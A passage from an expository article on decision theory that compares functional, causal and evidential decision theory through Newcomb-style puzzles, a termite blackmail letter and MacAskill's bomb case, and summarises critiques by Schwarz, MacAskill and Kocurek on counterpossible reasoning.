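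Soares replied that every decision involves contradictions of this kind. A deterministic agent will perform only one of its available acts, so a full enough description of the agent rules out the others. The agent still has to imagine those acts to compare them. It decides well if the outcomes its decision rule makes inconsistent are the bad ones. On this view, if a player would take one box on seeing the million, a perfect predictor using the conditional rule cannot consistently leave the box empty.

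In Soares's example, the cosmic ray problem, an agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit the agent's brain and make the agent do the opposite of what it normally would, in which case it would need a $1,000 hospital check. The agent also knows that it will take the $100 if and only if a ray hits it.

An evidential agent reasons that taking the $100 would mean it had been hit by a cosmic ray, for a net loss of $900, so it takes the $1. This makes the description true, since only a cosmic ray would lead it to take the $100. A causal agent sees that taking the money can't attract cosmic rays and takes the $100 without being hit, so the description is false. A functional agent does the same.

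This example supports the claim that consistency depends on the agent's decision rule, just as the fixed points of a set-up depend on its response functions. It also shows that a description can be consistent and still give the agent a poor reason for its choice. It doesn't favour functional over causal decision theory, because both rule out the bad outcome.

Demski and Garrabrant use a similar case to warn against repairing problems by adding a little uncertainty. An agent is almost certain to take the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It can now calculate what going right would lead to, but the result reflects the damage rather than the path itself. The driver who errs once in 10,000 cases raises the same concern, because the case that the small chance of error lets us consider may not be the one we want to know about.

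One test of the idea is a blackmail case in which the predictor reveals something to the agent. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of these is true: she has no termites and would pay on getting the letter, or she has termites and would refuse. The letter explains this rule.

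| Her policy | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

The prediction is conditional, so each combination of policy and termites has exactly one outcome. If the chance of termites is 10 percent, a homeowner who would pay loses $100,900 on average, and one who would refuse loses $100,000. Evidential decision theory nevertheless recommends paying once the letter has arrived, because paying would be evidence that the house has no termites. Causal and functional decision theory recommend refusing.

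The correspondent thought that a homeowner holding the letter could get rid of the termites by paying, since a perfect predictor never sends the letter to a payer who has them. Soares answered that her policy affects only when she gets the letter, and that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". If she has no termites, the predictor imagines her reading the letter, finds that she would refuse to pay, and so doesn't send it.

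This explanation is convincing when another outcome replaces the one the agent rules out. In the letter case, refusing replaces "letter, no termites" with "no letter, no termites", which is $1,000 better. An agent who does the opposite of whatever it is told rules out far more outcomes but gains nothing. As with the red and green box, Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the predictor must either be inaccurate or not reveal its prediction.

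With the transparent boxes, this agent takes one box if that box is empty and both boxes if it is full. Under the actual-choice rule, this makes every outcome inconsistent, but it doesn't win the agent any money. In practice the predictor would make a mistake, hide the boxes or refuse to play, and the description doesn't determine which. Under the conditional rule, the agent gets nothing. Making an outcome inconsistent is therefore useful only if we know what will happen instead.

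### Steering an agent by telling it the prediction

Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent who goes along with predictions has a different weakness. If several predictions would come true once the agent heard them, the predictor can control the agent by choosing which one to announce.

Suppose Anna tells Ben each morning whether he will take an umbrella, and he always does what she forecasts. Either forecast would come true, whatever the weather. Anna could have him carry an umbrella all summer and go without one all winter and never be wrong, so he cannot learn anything about the rain from her perfect record. If he decided by looking out of the window instead, only one forecast would be consistent each day, and she would have to find out which.

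With transparent boxes, this can cost the player money. Under the actual-choice rule, a player who takes one box only if it is full has two consistent outcomes: the box is full and the player takes only that box, or it is empty and the player takes both. A predictor who wants to save money can follow the rule and still leave the box empty, so the player gets $1,000. A player who always takes one box, even an empty one, gets $1,000,000 because the rule requires the predictor to fill it. This player never sees an empty box, so the policy never leads to the seemingly foolish choice of taking one.

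Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent can choose its pattern of responses to its own advantage. Suppose there are ten possible acts. If the agent complies with every forecast, the predictor can bring about any of the ten by forecasting it. If the agent would comply with only one forecast, an honest and accurate predictor that has to announce something must announce that one.

Evidential decision theory is especially easy to exploit in this way if the predictor is known to be infallible. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the theory ignores any act that the agent is certain not to perform. A player who sees a full box and knows that the predictor can't be wrong is certain that they will take only that box, so the theory ignores the option of taking both. It therefore recommends taking one box, but it would recommend taking both if the predictor had even a one in a trillion chance of error.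 In the ordinary Newcomb problem, its recommendation is the same whether the predictor is perfect or almost perfect.

This gets the player the million under the conditional rule, but only because the player accepts whatever the forecast implies. Suppose the predictor announces, "You will give me $100." An evidential agent who is certain that the announcement is true considers only paying, and so pays. An honest and infallible predictor can't make this announcement to an agent who would refuse, because the refusal would make it false.

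### Criticism of functional decision theory

Most academic decision theorists reject functional decision theory. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). One is that whether functional agents do better depends on how we measure success. Among people who see the million, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those who take one, and the same is true among people who see an empty box. Functional agents do better only if we also count how their policy affects what they see.

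Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent should take this into account, but denies that it makes the agent's choice rational once the agent can see what is in the boxes. Schwarz also thinks it would be insane to refuse a blackmailer who demands only one dollar and could otherwise ruin you, even if people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

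In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill gives an example where following the policy does the agent much more harm. You have to take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box, and taking the right box costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in the left box if and only if the simulation took the right box. The predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion. You read in a note that the predictor forecast you would take the right box, so the bomb is in the left one. Nobody else is alive, and nobody will ever predict you again.

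According to MacAskill, functional decision theory recommends the left box, because if your procedure chose left, the simulation would have chosen left too and there would be no bomb. This violates what MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that if you know exactly what each act will bring, you should choose the one with the best result.

If the predictor is infallible and the note is honest, a person who would take the left box after reading this note never gets to read it. The case is coherent if the predictor can err, but then someone who follows the advice to take the left box can burn to death. Evaluated before the prediction, the policy of taking the left box saves $100 almost every time, with a one in a trillion trillion risk of burning to death. It is the better policy unless burning to death is as bad as losing $100 trillion trillion. Many people would accept that risk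 in advance, but that doesn't answer MacAskill's question of what to do once you can see the bomb.

The example also doesn't specify what the simulation saw, a detail that mattered with the transparent boxes too. A critic of the argument noticed that there are at least three possible inputs (no note, a note forecasting "left" and a note forecasting "right") and so at least eight policies. If the simulation saw no note, you can plan to take the left box unless a note warns you of a bomb. The predictor then forecasts "left" and leaves out the bomb. If the predictor errs, you read the warning, take the right box for $100 and live. Functional decision theory would recommend this policy, so MacAskill's objection works only if the simulation also read a note forecasting "right".

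Another criticism is that the theory requires the agent to suppose something impossible. A decision procedure is a mathematical function, and if it returns "one box" for a given input, that is as necessary as the fact that 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,336. To evaluate taking both boxes, the agent has to suppose that the function returns something else for that input. Philosophers use the term "counterpossible" for a claim about what would follow from something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such claims, and call this the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory.

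Schwarz argues that mathematicians already reason from impossible suppositions in proofs by contradiction, and that anything follows from such suppositions. By that standard, if the procedure returned "both boxes", the large box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. MacAskill adds that the closest world where a sum comes out differently might contain no atoms, and therefore no boxes. MacAskill considers the theory "a promissory note" until somebody explains which consequences to keep.

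Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), is more optimistic, despite favouring causal decision theory. Kocurek points out that "my decision procedure" can mean the particular function I actually use, or whichever function I use in the world we are considering. That particular function could not have returned anything else, but I could easily have used a different function. Schwarz had similarly suggested that agents should suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes both boxes". People rarely know which function describes their decisions, so they can usually reason this way without supposing anything impossible. An AI that can read its own source code might not be able to.

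For such agents, Kocurek proposes treating an impossible supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean. For example, we can interpret the function's name as referring to a different function and ask what follows. This keeps the probabilities coherent, which Schwarz had doubted was possible. The proposal doesn't determine which of the many possible reinterpretations an agent should consider, and Kocurek leaves open which account of counterpossibles is best.

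Kocurek's distinction removes a mathematical impossibility, but not the one in the hitchhiker's story. A hitchhiker who doesn't know his own decision procedure can suppose without contradiction that it tells him not to pay. He still can't consistently suppose both that it tells him this and that a driver who predicts perfectly has brought him to town, unless the driver's prediction is about his response to the description of being in town, as Leong proposed.
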